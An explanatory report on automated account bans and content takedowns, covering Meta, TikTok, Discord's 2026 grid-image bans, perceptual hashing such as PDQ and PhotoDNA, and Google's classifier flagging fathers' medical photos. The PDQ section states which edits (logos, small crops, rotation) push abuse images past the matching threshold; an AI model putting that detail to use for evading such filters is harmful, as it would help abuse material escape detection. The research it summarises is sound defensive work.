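# Automated account bans and content takedowns on large platforms

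## How automated enforcement works on a large platform

Large platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok set rules about what people may post and who may hold an account, and they rely heavily on software to apply those rules. Automated enforcement means that software removes content or penalises an account without a person deciding the case first. The consequences for the user range from losing one post to account termination, the permanent loss of an account, which companies also call a ban, a disablement or a closure. A suspension is temporary and may cover only some functions, such as live broadcasting.

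Each system does a narrow task. One compares uploaded images with a list of known illegal images; another estimates how likely a message is to be a scam. Neither task requires knowing who the user is or how much the account matters to them. But a company can use such a system's output to close accounts automatically, and Facebook alone has more than 3 billion monthly users, according to Social Media Today. When an account is closed, a small business can lose its income, and an ordinary user can lose contact with friends and their library of photos and messages, as Michael McConnell writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*. McConnell sits on the Oversight Board, which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up to review its moderation decisions.

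### From detection to appeal

A case runs through five stages: detection, decision, penalty, notice and appeal. In the detection stage, a user may report a suspect item or account, but on the big platforms software usually finds it first. Some detectors examine content and others examine behaviour. Meta (2026) describes a system that stopped an account takeover by detecting the combination of a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, none of which would have alarmed a reviewer on its own.

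The decision is the judgement that the item or account breaks a rule. Software or a reviewer can make it, or software can settle the clear cases and pass the rest to a reviewer. The platform then applies a penalty, which at Meta is often a strike, a recorded violation that counts towards heavier penalties. According to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a first strike usually brings only a warning, and Meta disables accounts whose strikes reach a set number. For the gravest violations, such as posting child sexual exploitation content, Meta disables the account after a single violation.

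A notice tells the user what has happened and, ideally, why. An appeal asks the platform to look again, and a reversal withdraws the penalty. These stages can offer the user very little. Infobae's *Qué ocurrió cuando Meta utilizó la IA para bloquear cuentas* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times article, describes the case of Camille Hanson and her husband, who live in Portugal and ran an English-teaching business through Facebook and Instagram accounts with almost a million followers. She woke one night in March 2026 to a notice that Meta had marked the accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. She could not think what she had done. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused and told her she could not appeal again. Eric Cunningham, a teacher in Chicago, says in CBS News' *More Facebook, Instagram users say accounts wrongly banned over "sickening" allegations*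 that Meta never explained what had set off his ban and rejected his appeal within minutes.

These are the users' own versions of events, and Meta holds most of the evidence that could confirm or refute them. Its spokesman did acknowledge to the Times that older AI moderation tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised.

Software can carry out each of the five stages. It is hard to establish how often it does, even in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to file a "statement of reasons" for each moderation action that affects a user. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) describes earlier research which found that X, Facebook and Instagram disclosed heavy use of fully automated moderation in their periodic reports but filed the corresponding actions in the EU's database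 as not fully automated.

### What a system can recognise and what it may do

Decision authority is what a company lets an automated system do without human approval. People can easily confuse it with the system's ability to recognise violations, and a hypothetical case helps distinguish the two.

The same error by a classifier, a trained model that scores how likely an item is to belong to a category, can do very different amounts of harm depending on what the company lets the classifier do. Suppose a fraud classifier wrongly gives a high score to a post in which a language teacher offers a discounted course and asks readers to pay through a link. If the classifier can only queue posts for review, a moderator spends a few seconds reading the post and leaves it up. If it can remove posts, the teacher loses her advertisement until she appeals or rewrites it. If it can terminate accounts, she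 loses her customers, her archive and her usual way of telling anyone what happened.

Whether a classifier is accurate enough depends on what it is used for. An error rate that is acceptable in a review queue may be intolerable in a system that closes accounts, and a company can move the same model from review to account closure without improving it. The Oversight Board raises this concern about Meta's immediate bans, where an automated error harms the user far more than a deleted post or a strike would.

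An automated ban can punish the wrong person even when the system correctly identifies prohibited content. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026) reports that Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. The article leaves open whether the hackers posted such material. If they did, the detector may have identified it correctly, but Rodney was penalized for what they posted.

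Human reviewers also do little to limit the software's authority if they don't have time to disagree with it. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes outsourced moderators who review hundreds of items a day and must decide each in seconds, using memorised policies that change frequently.

### The vocabulary of error

A false positive is a lawful, rule-abiding item or account that the system treats as a violation, such as the language teacher's post. A false negative is a violation that the system misses, and it can harm people too. In the case the Oversight Board reviewed, an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers posted two images with a bullseye over a journalist's face. Meta identified them as threats only after the journalist had complained to employees she knew.

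The false positive rate is the share of all innocent items that the system flags. Precision is the share of flagged or removed items that really were violations. People mix them up because both sound like "accuracy", but they have different denominators.

Meta publishes two figures on mistaken enforcement. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, which means that roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced in a quarter. The figures are compatible because the first is a share of enforcement actions and the second is a share of all items. The second includes violating items in the total, but there are so few of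 them that excluding them would hardly change the result. It is the relevant figure for somebody about to post, while the first matters more to somebody whose post has just been removed. Both are Meta's own measurements, and neither separates closed accounts from deleted posts.

The base rate is the share of all items that are violations before any screening. When it is low, even a system that seldom errs on innocent items can produce many false positives and few correct catches, because it screens so many innocent items. Base rates vary widely from rule to rule. Meta (2026) estimates that fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's daily users in the last quarter of 2025, whereas adult nudity accounted for less than 0.1% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. These figures describe what is left after enforcement, so they are only a rough guide to the true base rates.

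A threshold is the score or similarity at which a system acts. Lowering it catches more violations but also more innocent people, and raising it does the reverse. Better engineering can ease this trade-off, but someone still has to judge which mistake is worse, and money can influence that judgement. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that Meta bans an advertiser for fraud only at 95% certainty. In a lawsuit filed in April 2026, the Consumer Federation of America alleges that Meta set its enforcement thresholds to favour advertisers who spend heavily.

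### How much platforms remove

McConnell writes that Meta disables accounts "amounting to billions every year". Fake accounts alone are enough to explain that figure. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it acted against about 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, and that recent quarterly totals had ranged from 687 million to 1.4 billion. PPC Land reports that VAB, a video advertising trade body with a commercial interest in making Meta look bad, added up Meta's published figures for all of 2025 and got 3.5 billion. That is more than the number of people who use Facebook in a month.

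Meta's count of fake accounts does not show how many real people lose their accounts, because it includes any real person the software mistakes for a fake. Meta also told the committee that its automated systems had found 99.9% of the fakes before any user reported them, but that figure does not show whether the systems were right. The Oversight Board wants platforms to publish the total number of accounts they disable, with immediate bans broken down by rule. Without that breakdown, outsiders cannot even roughly estimate how many of the billions of accounts counted as fake belonged to real people.

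TikTok removed 184,012,576 videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5% of everything users uploaded, according to IT-Online (2026). Automated detection accounted for 178,014,154 of the removals, or 97%, compared with 87% the quarter before, based on the totals IT-Online gave then. This large rise could reflect a change in how TikTok counts as much as a change in how it moderates. TikTok reinstated 8,838,710 videos after further review, a little under 5% of the number it removed and nearly the same proportion as in the previous quarter. It also removed 86 million fake accounts and took action against almost 26 million accounts it suspected belonged to children under 13, according to B360 Nepal (2026).

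Trujillo and colleagues counted 630 million statements of reasons that the eight largest social media platforms issued in the European Union in the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day.

### Why platforms automate

The most obvious reason for automation is volume. If 184 million videos are 0.5% of TikTok's uploads, users upload about 37 billion videos a quarter, or 400 million a day. Even if each reviewer could check 500 videos a day, a generous estimate, checking everything would take about 800,000 people working every day. Blackwell cites an industry estimate of just over 100,000 people in trust and safety jobs worldwide, including policy staff and engineers. Moderation also has to cover many languages. Meta says its newer systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier coverage was around 80 languages.

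Speed matters because much of the harm comes early. A scam link harms people in the first hours, and a threat that stays up while awaiting review leaves its target exposed, as happened to the journalist in the Oversight Board's case.

Legal duties also encourage automation. US law requires a company that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Meta's platforms sent the centre over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation in the last quarter of 2025, more than 2 million of which concerned photos and videos that people had shared or re-shared. Local law in some countries also requires Meta to block material automatically and at scale.

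Automation also reduces human moderators' exposure to disturbing material, and of the reasons for using it, this seems the hardest to argue with. Blackwell describes outsourced moderators in poorer countries who earn low wages for constant exposure to objectionable material. When software can remove an abuse image by itself, no moderator has to view it. Meta lists the repetitive review of graphic content among the tasks it wants to automate.

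Of their reasons for automating moderation, companies mention cost least. Meta intends to rely less on outside moderation vendors as its AI systems improve, and some months after announcing this it dismissed thousands of employees, including some who did this kind of work, according to Infobae. Software may well be cheaper whether or not it is more accurate, so someone outside the company needs to check its accuracy claims. Meta says its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. That may be true, but users can learn little about their chance of a wrongful ban from a 13% improvement on an unstated error rate, particularly when the comparison is with people who had seconds to decide.

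### From copyright notices to AI moderators

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 required companies to set up formal procedures for material that might infringe copyright, and Blackwell counts such laws among the origins of professional moderation. In 2007 YouTube introduced Content ID, which matches uploads against copyright owners' files. In 2009 Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA, which matches uploads against known child abuse images. When the pandemic sent moderators home in March 2020, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter let software act on more cases without human review. In January 2025 Meta cut back automated detection but kept its proactive searches for illegal and severe content. In March 2026 it announced that more advanced AI would make more moderation decisions over the next few years, wherever it consistently outperformed existing methods. Bloomberg's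 *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the tools Meta was testing as built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Meta's announcement promised that people would keep "a key role" when users contest a disabled account, but the New York Times reported in July that AI was handling more and more of the appeals too.

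## Matching uploads against databases of known illegal images

The same illegal image can circulate for years after an investigator first identifies it. In *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) conservatively estimate that Australian police alone may be exposed hundreds of thousands of times a year to material they have already seen. Platforms also encounter the same images repeatedly, so they compare each upload with a database of known images. The database can store a short code computed from each image, known as a hash, instead of the image itself. The platform's software computes the same kind of code for every upload and looks for a match.

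Matching checks whether an upload is the same picture as one that somebody has already judged illegal. It cannot find abuse material that nobody has catalogued yet, so platforms use classifiers for that much harder task. Matching can still go wrong in two ways. The software can match a harmless picture to an illegal one, which appears to be what happened on the chat platform Discord in 2026. It can also correctly match a picture that should never have been in the database, as happened with a Colombian cartoon.

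### Cryptographic and perceptual hashes

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, is a code computed from the bytes of a file. Changing a single pixel changes the hash completely, so two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical, provided the hash function is secure. This makes cryptographic hashes ideal for identifying exact copies, but much less useful for images that people pass around, because apps convert and shrink them and people add captions and watermarks. Each of these changes produces an unrelated hash, even when a viewer could hardly tell the pictures apart.

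A perceptual hash is a short code computed from a picture as it appears on a screen, so that similar-looking images get similar codes. The software looks for codes that are close, whereas a cryptographic system looks for identical ones. The software has no information about what the picture shows. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, explains that two very similar photos of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photos of the same hamburger should not.

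### A small worked example

Ofcom also works through a simplified example of hashing. The software converts a photo to greyscale, shrinks it, divides it into a five-by-five grid and averages the brightness within each square. A square that is brighter than the average of all 25 gets a 1, and any other square gets a 0. Reading the digits row by row gives the code 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011.

Suppose a database contains this code and two people upload pictures. One uploads the same photo with a dark logo in the bottom right corner, which turns two bright squares dark. The other uploads an unrelated photo. The software counts the places where each new code differs from the stored one. This count is called the Hamming distance, and the software reports a match if it is no greater than the threshold, which is 3 in this example.

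| Picture | Code | Distance from stored code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored image | 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011 | 0 | |
| Same photo with a logo | 01000 01010 01010 01110 11010 | 2 | Match |
| Unrelated photo | 00110 11001 01101 10110 10011 | 13 | No match |

The unrelated photo is about as far away as expected, since two random 25-digit codes differ in 12 or 13 places on average. But 25 digits are far too few for a real system. A random code has roughly one chance in 13,000 of differing in at most 3 places from any particular stored code, so almost every upload would match something in a database of a million codes.

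### PDQ, a published algorithm

Facebook made its image-matching algorithm, PDQ, public in August 2019. PDQ converts an image into a hash, which Meta describes as a 256-bit signature (a string of 256 ones and zeros). According to Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), companies and non-profits can share hashes more easily than the images behind them.

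The software first shrinks the picture, converts it to grey and smooths it down to 64 by 64 points, according to pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), the documentation for an outside programmer's version. These steps resemble the hand-worked example, but PDQ then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a sum of wave patterns running from coarse to fine. It keeps the 256 coarsest patterns and writes a 1 for each one whose value is above the median and a 0 for the rest. Because this discards fine detail, re-saving a photo at lower quality barely affects its code.

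Meta's specification, as the same documentation quotes it, recommends treating two codes as a match when their distance is 31 or less. Dalins and colleagues give the figure as 30. The two thresholds are almost the same in practice because two codes from good-quality images always differ in an even number of places. This is because the cut-off between ones and zeros is the median, so each code has equal numbers of both.

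Dalins and colleagues at the Australian Federal Police and Monash University tested PDQ on 225,887 images that police had classified as child exploitation material. They altered each image and measured how much its code changed. When they changed only the file format, 99.96% of the altered images still matched. Almost all copies shrunk to 256 pixels long also matched. When they put an opaque police logo in the corner, the threshold of 30 would have missed just over half of the images. Cropping away even less than 5% of a picture, or rotating it by more than about 5 degrees, could also push it over the threshold.

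PDQ misses altered copies quite easily, so a platform has reason to loosen its matching threshold. PDQ can also compute extra codes for rotated and mirrored versions of an image, and Dalins and colleagues found that these brought cropped copies to an average distance of about 57 from the originals. A platform would still have to raise the threshold to nearly 60 to catch them, and the researchers warn that both the extra codes and the higher threshold would produce more false positives.

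### What is public about PhotoDNA

PDQ is relatively easy to examine. PhotoDNA, the older system from Microsoft and Dartmouth College, is more widely used, but much less about it is public. Microsoft licenses it for free to law enforcement and other eligible organisations. Ofcom groups it with algorithms that divide a picture into squares, and says these can record roughly how strong the edges are in each square.

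PhotoDNA's code is 1,152 bits long, according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, and Microsoft has never published the exact algorithm. Leaked software lets researchers generate codes from images, but they still cannot see the mathematical steps in between. Secrecy makes it harder to find ways around the hash but, as Ofcom acknowledges, it also prevents independent scrutiny that might reduce accidental errors.

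The best-known claim about PhotoDNA's accuracy is hard to check. In 2023 the European Commission told the EU's Parliament and Council that over 150 organisations used PhotoDNA and that its false positive rate was at most 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the false positive rate to a 2019 report by Farid, who created PhotoDNA with Microsoft, but found no explanation there of how he arrived at it.

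The Commission also doesn't say what the 50 billion counts. If it counts uploads, false matches would be extremely rare. If it counts comparisons between one upload and one database entry, a database of a million entries would produce a false match for about one upload in 50,000, which would add up to a great many on a large platform.

### Why grids can match when random codes would not

Chance alone would almost never produce a false match with a code as long as PDQ's. If every bit were a coin toss, two unrelated codes would differ in 128 places on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A distance of 31 is 12 standard deviations below that average, and the probability of a distance that small or smaller is roughly 1 in 10^37. If a platform compared a trillion uploads with ten million database entries, the expected number of chance matches would be about a billionth of a billionth.

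The bits of a perceptual hash aren't random, however, because they describe the layout of light and dark in a picture, and many pictures have similar layouts. In the five-by-five example, a chessboard with five squares a side gives the code 10101 01010 10101 01010 10101. So does a tiled floor, a game texture or anything else whose light and dark squares fall in the same places. If the database contained a picture with a strongly tiled background, a harmless picture of a grid might well fall within the matching threshold. A longer code makes this less likely by recording more of the layout, but it can't distinguish two pictures whose coarse layouts are alike.

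In a plain image, all the squares are nearly the same shade, so slight variations decide which ones count as brighter than average, and the resulting code carries little information about the picture. PDQ therefore gives each image a quality score from 0 to 100, based on how much the brightness changes across it, and Meta recommends discarding codes from images that score 49 or less. This should exclude a photo of a blank wall, but probably not one of a chessboard, which has strong edges.

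The risk of false matches depends heavily on what an algorithm records about an image. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) compared unrelated images from a collection of a million Flickr photos. The distances between PDQ's codes clustered very tightly, which helps limit false positives. Colourhash, also tested, did far worse, assigning each of three codes to more than 20,000 images.

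Pictures of faces also share a common layout, though less obviously. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested NeuralHash, which Apple designed to find known CSAM in users' iCloud photos, a plan it withdrew after criticism. NeuralHash's codes are 96 bits long. If the codes were random, one would need to hash about 280 trillion pictures before expecting two to share a code. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found several shared codes among only about 65,000 unmanipulated pictures of faces. They also found unrelated images with very similar PhotoDNA codes.

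The researchers looked for a match between any two of 65,000 pictures, which make about 2 billion pairs. An ordinary user's photo is much less likely to match by accident, because it has to match an entry in one particular database. Still, the study seems to show that accidental matches are a practical possibility even with a long code.

### The Discord bans of 2026

Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, many of whom play video games. In early July 2026, some complained that it had banned them for posting pictures of grids. The images included chessboards, spreadsheets, game textures and screenshots of Minecraft inventories, which show items in rows of square slots. According to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026), the controversy began when one user, tallcowyt, claimed that Discord's moderation system treated any image of a square grid as malicious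 and banned whoever posted it.

*Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts* (donn, 2026), a post on the discussion site Tildes, reproduces a thread on X in which Discord explained what happened. Discord's systems match uploads against known harmful material. Discord said that because similarity matching can produce false positives, a member of staff "always reviews flagged content before any action is taken". During the review, the system is supposed to pause the user's uploads and leave the account open.

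A bug made the system ban accounts instead. When staff reviewed the images and cleared the users, the same bug kept the bans from lifting automatically.

According to this explanation, the harm came mostly from a bug that in effect let Discord's matching software terminate accounts, when it was only supposed to block a user's uploads temporarily. Human review, which should have protected users, took place but made no difference to them. Discord admitted that it should have caught the problem sooner, which seems right, since the bans had been accumulating since May.

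The published counts differ slightly. Discord's thread gives about 8,200 affected accounts from May "through last week, plus the 200 more this past weekend", or about 8,400 in total. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) reports that Stanislav Vishnevskiy, Discord's chief technology officer, gave about 200 over the weekend and about 8,000 more since May, or about 8,200 in total. Vishnevskiy may have rounded the larger number down, or whoever wrote the thread may have added the weekend's bans to a total that already included them. The thread is more explicit, so 8,400 is the better estimate, though the difference matters little.

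Vishnevskiy attributed only the weekend's 200 or so bans to "grid-like images" and said that the other 8,000 involved other benign images. PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) mistakenly attributes all the bans to grids. Discord did not say what the other images showed. The grid bans made the failure visible, after thousands of people had apparently lost their accounts over less memorable pictures without attracting much attention.

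Discord didn't name its algorithm in the thread either. In the post's title, donn blamed a "neural hash collision", and in the text suggested PhotoDNA, but Discord's explanation mentioned neither. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel list Discord among the platforms that use PhotoDNA, so it is a reasonable guess, but Discord could have used a different system for these matches. The thread also doesn't specify what kind of harmful material the images had matched, or explain why the grid bans came in a single weekend when the bug had existed since May. A looser threshold or a new database entry with a grid-like layout would fit that timing.

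The bug revealed how often matching flags harmless images, a figure platforms rarely publish. If the system had worked as Discord intended, about 8,400 people would have had their uploads temporarily paused, and outsiders would not have heard about it. Over the roughly two months since May, that is well over a hundred innocent users a day. They are a tiny proportion of Discord's users, and a company could easily accept that error rate if the penalty were only a pause.

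The 8,400 false matches are also difficult to reconcile with a false positive rate of 1 in 50 billion uploads. At that rate, they would require 420 trillion uploads, or about 2 million from every monthly user. If Discord was using PhotoDNA, either the rate applies to single comparisons or it does not describe how the system performs in practice.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) records that Discord later reinstated the affected accounts, and Discord said it had unbanned everyone. Windows Central reported that other users disputed this in a community note, a user-written correction attached to Discord's post on X.

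### When the database is wrong

A matching system can work perfectly and still remove the wrong image, because it doesn't check whether the images in its database belong there. In the case with the best public evidence, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a political cartoon in September 2020. The drawing resembled the official crest of the country's National Police and showed three figures in police uniform with batons raised over their heads, apparently kicking and beating another figure.

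The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) overturned Meta's removal of a cartoon two years after a user posted it. Meta had wrongly added the cartoon to a Media Matching Service bank, one of its databases of images that break its rules. Meta's software can remove posts that match images in these banks, so it took down the user's post along with other people's copies.

Popular Science's *Facebook's automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board* quotes the Board's finding that 215 users appealed against removals of the cartoon and 98% of them won. Each successful appeal reversed only one removal. Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board, so the software could go on removing it from other people's pages. There must have been at least 215 removals, and probably a good deal more, because many people never appeal.

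Improving the hash would not have helped any of these users, because the software had correctly recognised the cartoon. A stricter threshold can reduce false matches like Discord's, but here the remedy has to start with the database. Meta could have found the bad entry from the appeals alone. If the first ten or twenty people to appeal over the same entry nearly all win, the entry is almost certainly wrong.

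The Board told Meta to remove non-violating images from its banks quickly, and to limit the time between flagging an entry for re-review and deleting it. Meta's response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, said that some teams were still building ways to flag doubtful entries. The company was also in the early stages of introducing a "hygiene sweep" that would use appeals to find patterns in false positives. That sounds like the right mechanism, and I am a little surprised that a company removing images on this scale did not already have it.

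Outsiders cannot easily check whether matching works. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2022) told the Board in a public comment that Meta discloses little about its matching bank. CDT could not tell whether the bank included hashes from the database of terrorist content that technology companies share through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body. A mistaken entry in a shared database can cause removals at every company that uses it.

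Errors in a CSAM database would be even harder to find than the Colombian cartoon, which anyone could look at and recognize as political satire. Ofcom notes that outsiders may be unable to check why an entry is in a database when possessing the original file would be a crime. Some operators keep only the hashes, so even their own moderators may be unable to confirm that an upload matches the original. Keeping the originals would allow checks, but Ofcom warns that this can be expensive and sometimes illegal.

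## Classifiers that judge new images, and the parents who lost Google accounts

Hash matching misses newly made abuse images, which are the most urgent to find because the child in them may still be living with the abuser. Google built a classifier to score such images and began offering it to other organisations in 2018. In February 2021 the classifier flagged photos that two fathers had taken to help doctors treat their sons. Google closed both men's accounts, reported the images, and refused to reopen the accounts even after the police cleared the fathers.

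### How a classifier scores an unseen image

Developers train a classifier on a large set of images that people have labelled as abuse or harmless. The classifier scores each image, and a training program compares the score with the label and slightly adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, the abuse images mostly score high and the harmless ones mostly score low. Because the numbers encode visual patterns that many images share, the classifier can also score images it has never processed.

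Google trained its classifier partly on suspected abuse images from users' accounts, according to The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022). It added harmless pictures so that the classifier would not flag photos of babies in the bath or children running through sprinklers.

Bath photos are comparatively easy for a classifier to judge because the tub and toys are visible. A close-up taken for a doctor may include no such context. Suppose a training set contains 100 almost identical close-ups, 80 from abusers and 20 from parents documenting an illness. A classifier can do no better than score them all at about 0.8, because nothing in the pictures distinguishes the parents' from the abusers', and adding more examples of the same kind would not change that. A threshold below 0.8 flags all 20 parents, while one above it misses all 80 abusers.

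Google still has good reason to want such a tool. In the slide presentation *Rethinking the detection of child sexual abuse imagery on the internet*, 84% of reported images and 91% of reported videos had only one report each. Jasper (2022), a Google vice-president, wrote in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* that about 90% of the imagery Google reports matches material somebody has already identified. These figures are compatible because a few widely shared images can account for most reports. For example, if 84 of 100 images are reported once and the other 16 are reported 57 times each, there are about 1,000 reports, and roughly 900 of them concern an image that has been reported before.

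The remaining tenth can help police protect children. Google's *What is CSAM?* describes a report about pictures of elementary school children in a classroom, some of which were new to Google. The report led police to identify and protect two children. Google also adds hashes of newly confirmed images to the set it uses for matching, which can help block later copies.

### What Google has published about its classifier

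Google introduced the classifier to help reviewers. In *Using AI to help organizations detect and report child sexual abuse material*, Todorovic and Chaudhuri (2018) wrote that it shows reviewers the images most likely to be abuse material first, and that with it one reviewer could act on 700% more material in the same time.

Google's *Fighting child sexual abuse online* illustrates the claim with a reviewer who has to find 7,500 abuse images among 100,000 suspected ones. At ten seconds an image, the reviewer can check 14,400 in a 40-hour week and finds about 1,070 abuse images. If the reviewer sees the likeliest images first, the same week yields over 7,000. That is about 550% more, so "700%" is slightly too high. The gain is still very large, but it measures how much faster a reviewer finds abuse images among those already under suspicion. It doesn't show how often the classifier flags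 an ordinary family's photos, among which abuse images are far rarer than the 7.5% in this example.

Other organisations can send images to the classifier free of charge through Google's Content Safety API. A company might send images that users have reported or that its own pornography filter has flagged. The API returns a priority for each image, and the company's reviewers start with the highest. Google tells partners that they must conduct their own review before acting. Companies including Meta and TikTok have received the technology, according to a New York Times article reprinted by NZ Herald. Jasper wrote in 2022 that partners had used the API to process over four billion images in 30 days.

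Google has published much less about how often the classifier is wrong. Jasper calls the company's false positive rate "incredibly low", but attributes this to matching against confirmed material, which is a different technology. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which covers messaging services in the EU, gives Google's error figures only for hash matching. Google's reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that its hash-matching software flagged in 2024, or 0.54%.

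Yubo, a social app, gave the Commission figures for its detection of new abuse images and of grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust for sexual purposes. Its moderators took no action on 20% of the flagged cases in 2023 and 13% in 2024. These figures mix images with conversations, so they are weak evidence of Google's error rate, but they suggest that judging new material is much harder than recognising known material.

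Vendors' precision figures also need careful reading. The Commission writes that Thorn, a child-safety organisation, can set its classifier to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". The second figure does not follow from the first, because precision is the share of flagged images that are correctly flagged, while the false positive rate is the share of innocent images that are flagged.

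Google's newest published use of its classifiers is to tag abuse images that are probably AI-generated, so that investigators can prioritise real children in danger. Brooks (2026), in *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM*, reports that the system tagged roughly 50,000 files in 30 days, about 6% of those it analysed. Investigators in Wyoming also use the Content Safety API to sort digital evidence. In both uses the software adds information to a case that people are already handling, so an error would probably do less damage than one that starts a case.

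### Two fathers in February 2021

Mark, a stay-at-home father in San Francisco, gave The New York Times only his first name. One Friday night he noticed that his toddler had a painful swelling in the genital area, and he took photos with his Android phone to track it. His wife called a nurse, who arranged a video appointment for the next morning because of the pandemic and asked for photos in advance. Mark's wife texted some close-ups from his phone to hers and uploaded them to the health provider's messaging system. The doctor used them to diagnose the problem and prescribed antibiotics, which quickly cleared it up.

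Mark's phone also backed up the photos automatically to Google's servers, where the classifier flagged them. Two days after he took them, Google disabled his account for "harmful content" that might be illegal. A link listed child sexual abuse among the possible reasons, and Mark guessed what had happened. He had once worked as an engineer on another company's tool for taking down videos and knew that such systems often involve a human reviewer, so he expected the reviewer to clear things up. He appealed and explained the infection. A few days later, Google rejected the appeal without giving a reason.

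By then Google had made its legally required report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Within a week of the photos, the San Francisco police were searching his data. Their warrants covered everything in his Google account, including his internet searches, location history, messages and photos. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred" and tried to contact Mark, but could not reach him by phone or email because Google had shut off both. Mark learned of the investigation only in December 2021, when copies of the warrants arrived by post.

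Mark asked the investigator to tell Google he was innocent, but the investigator said there was nothing he could do. Mark then appealed again with the police report. Google refused again and later told him it would permanently delete the account. He asked a lawyer about suing, but decided it was not worth the likely cost of $7,000. A user who did sue Google over an account closed on CSAM allegations lost, as Eric Goldman's blog reports in *Google Can Terminate Account Based on CSAM Allegations* (2024).

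Mark lost more than a decade of emails, photos and contacts, including the record of his son's first years. Google was also his mobile provider, so he lost his phone number. Without the number and the email address, he could not receive the security codes for his accounts at other companies.

Cassio, a father in Houston, ran into the same trouble a day after Mark. His son also had a genital infection, and a paediatrician asked for photos. Cassio took them on an Android phone, which backed them up to Google Photos, and he sent them to his wife through Google's chat service. Google disabled his account while he was buying a house. When he asked his mortgage broker to use a different email address, the broker became suspicious, and Cassio's estate agent had to vouch for him.

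A Houston detective called Cassio in for questioning that autumn. He showed the detective his messages with the paediatrician, and the police quickly cleared him. Google still would not return his paid account, which he had used for about ten years. A customer support representative told him that sending the pictures to his wife had broken the chat service's rules against exploiting children.

The center said it alerted authorities to more than 4,260 "potential new child victims" in 2021. That total included Mark's and Cassio's sons. Outsiders don't know how many other cases ended the same way, so they cannot use the total to measure how many abused children the system found.

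### Why the specialists' review did not help

Google told Gizmodo, for its article *Google Flagged Parents’ Photos of Sick Children as Sexual Abuse*, that child safety experts review flagged content and consult paediatricians to help them recognise when users may be seeking medical advice. If Google followed that process, a person approved both reports, so these cases fall outside the strict definition of automated enforcement. They also show that human review of the image is not enough to protect an innocent user.

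The classifier's flag on Mark's photos is fairly easy to defend. The Times reporter who saw them found it understandable, because they were explicit pictures of a child's genitals. Google wanted the software to find such pictures and pass them to a reviewer. The more serious mistakes came afterwards, when the people with authority over the account lacked the relevant facts or gave them too little weight.

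Like the classifier, a reviewer who sees only the image cannot tell that a nurse asked for it. Paediatricians can teach reviewers what various illnesses look like, but that only helps when the illness is visible. Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, said that reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photos, but Mark had been photographing a swelling. Parents also take such photos because a child says that something hurts, even when nothing looks wrong.

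Lilley's second reason was that reviewers searching the rest of Mark's account had found a six-month-old video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which they also considered problematic. Mark didn't remember the video and couldn't check it because Google had locked him out. He said it sounded like a morning when he had filmed his wife and son in bed. The police had all the same material and found no abuse. The video makes Google's suspicion easier to understand, but searching years of family photos is quite likely to turn up a second ambiguous picture.

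Google's handling of the appeals is harder to excuse, because by then it had Mark's explanation and, later, the police report. Anybody can claim that a doctor asked for a photo, though, and a company cannot safely reopen an account on the user's word alone. Dave Willner, a former trust and safety worker at several technology companies, told the newspaper in a later article that paedophiles also collect and share pictures that parents took innocently. That is a reason to stop such a picture from spreading, but a much weaker reason to keep the parent who took it out of his email after detectives have examined the case.

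Google also told Gizmodo that it follows US law in defining CSAM. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor who studies child pornography crimes, agreed with the police that medical images did not qualify, because the parent takes them for nonsexual reasons. If they are right, a photo's legality depends partly on why it was taken, so a reviewer can't reliably apply the legal definition by looking at the image alone. But Google stood by both decisions.

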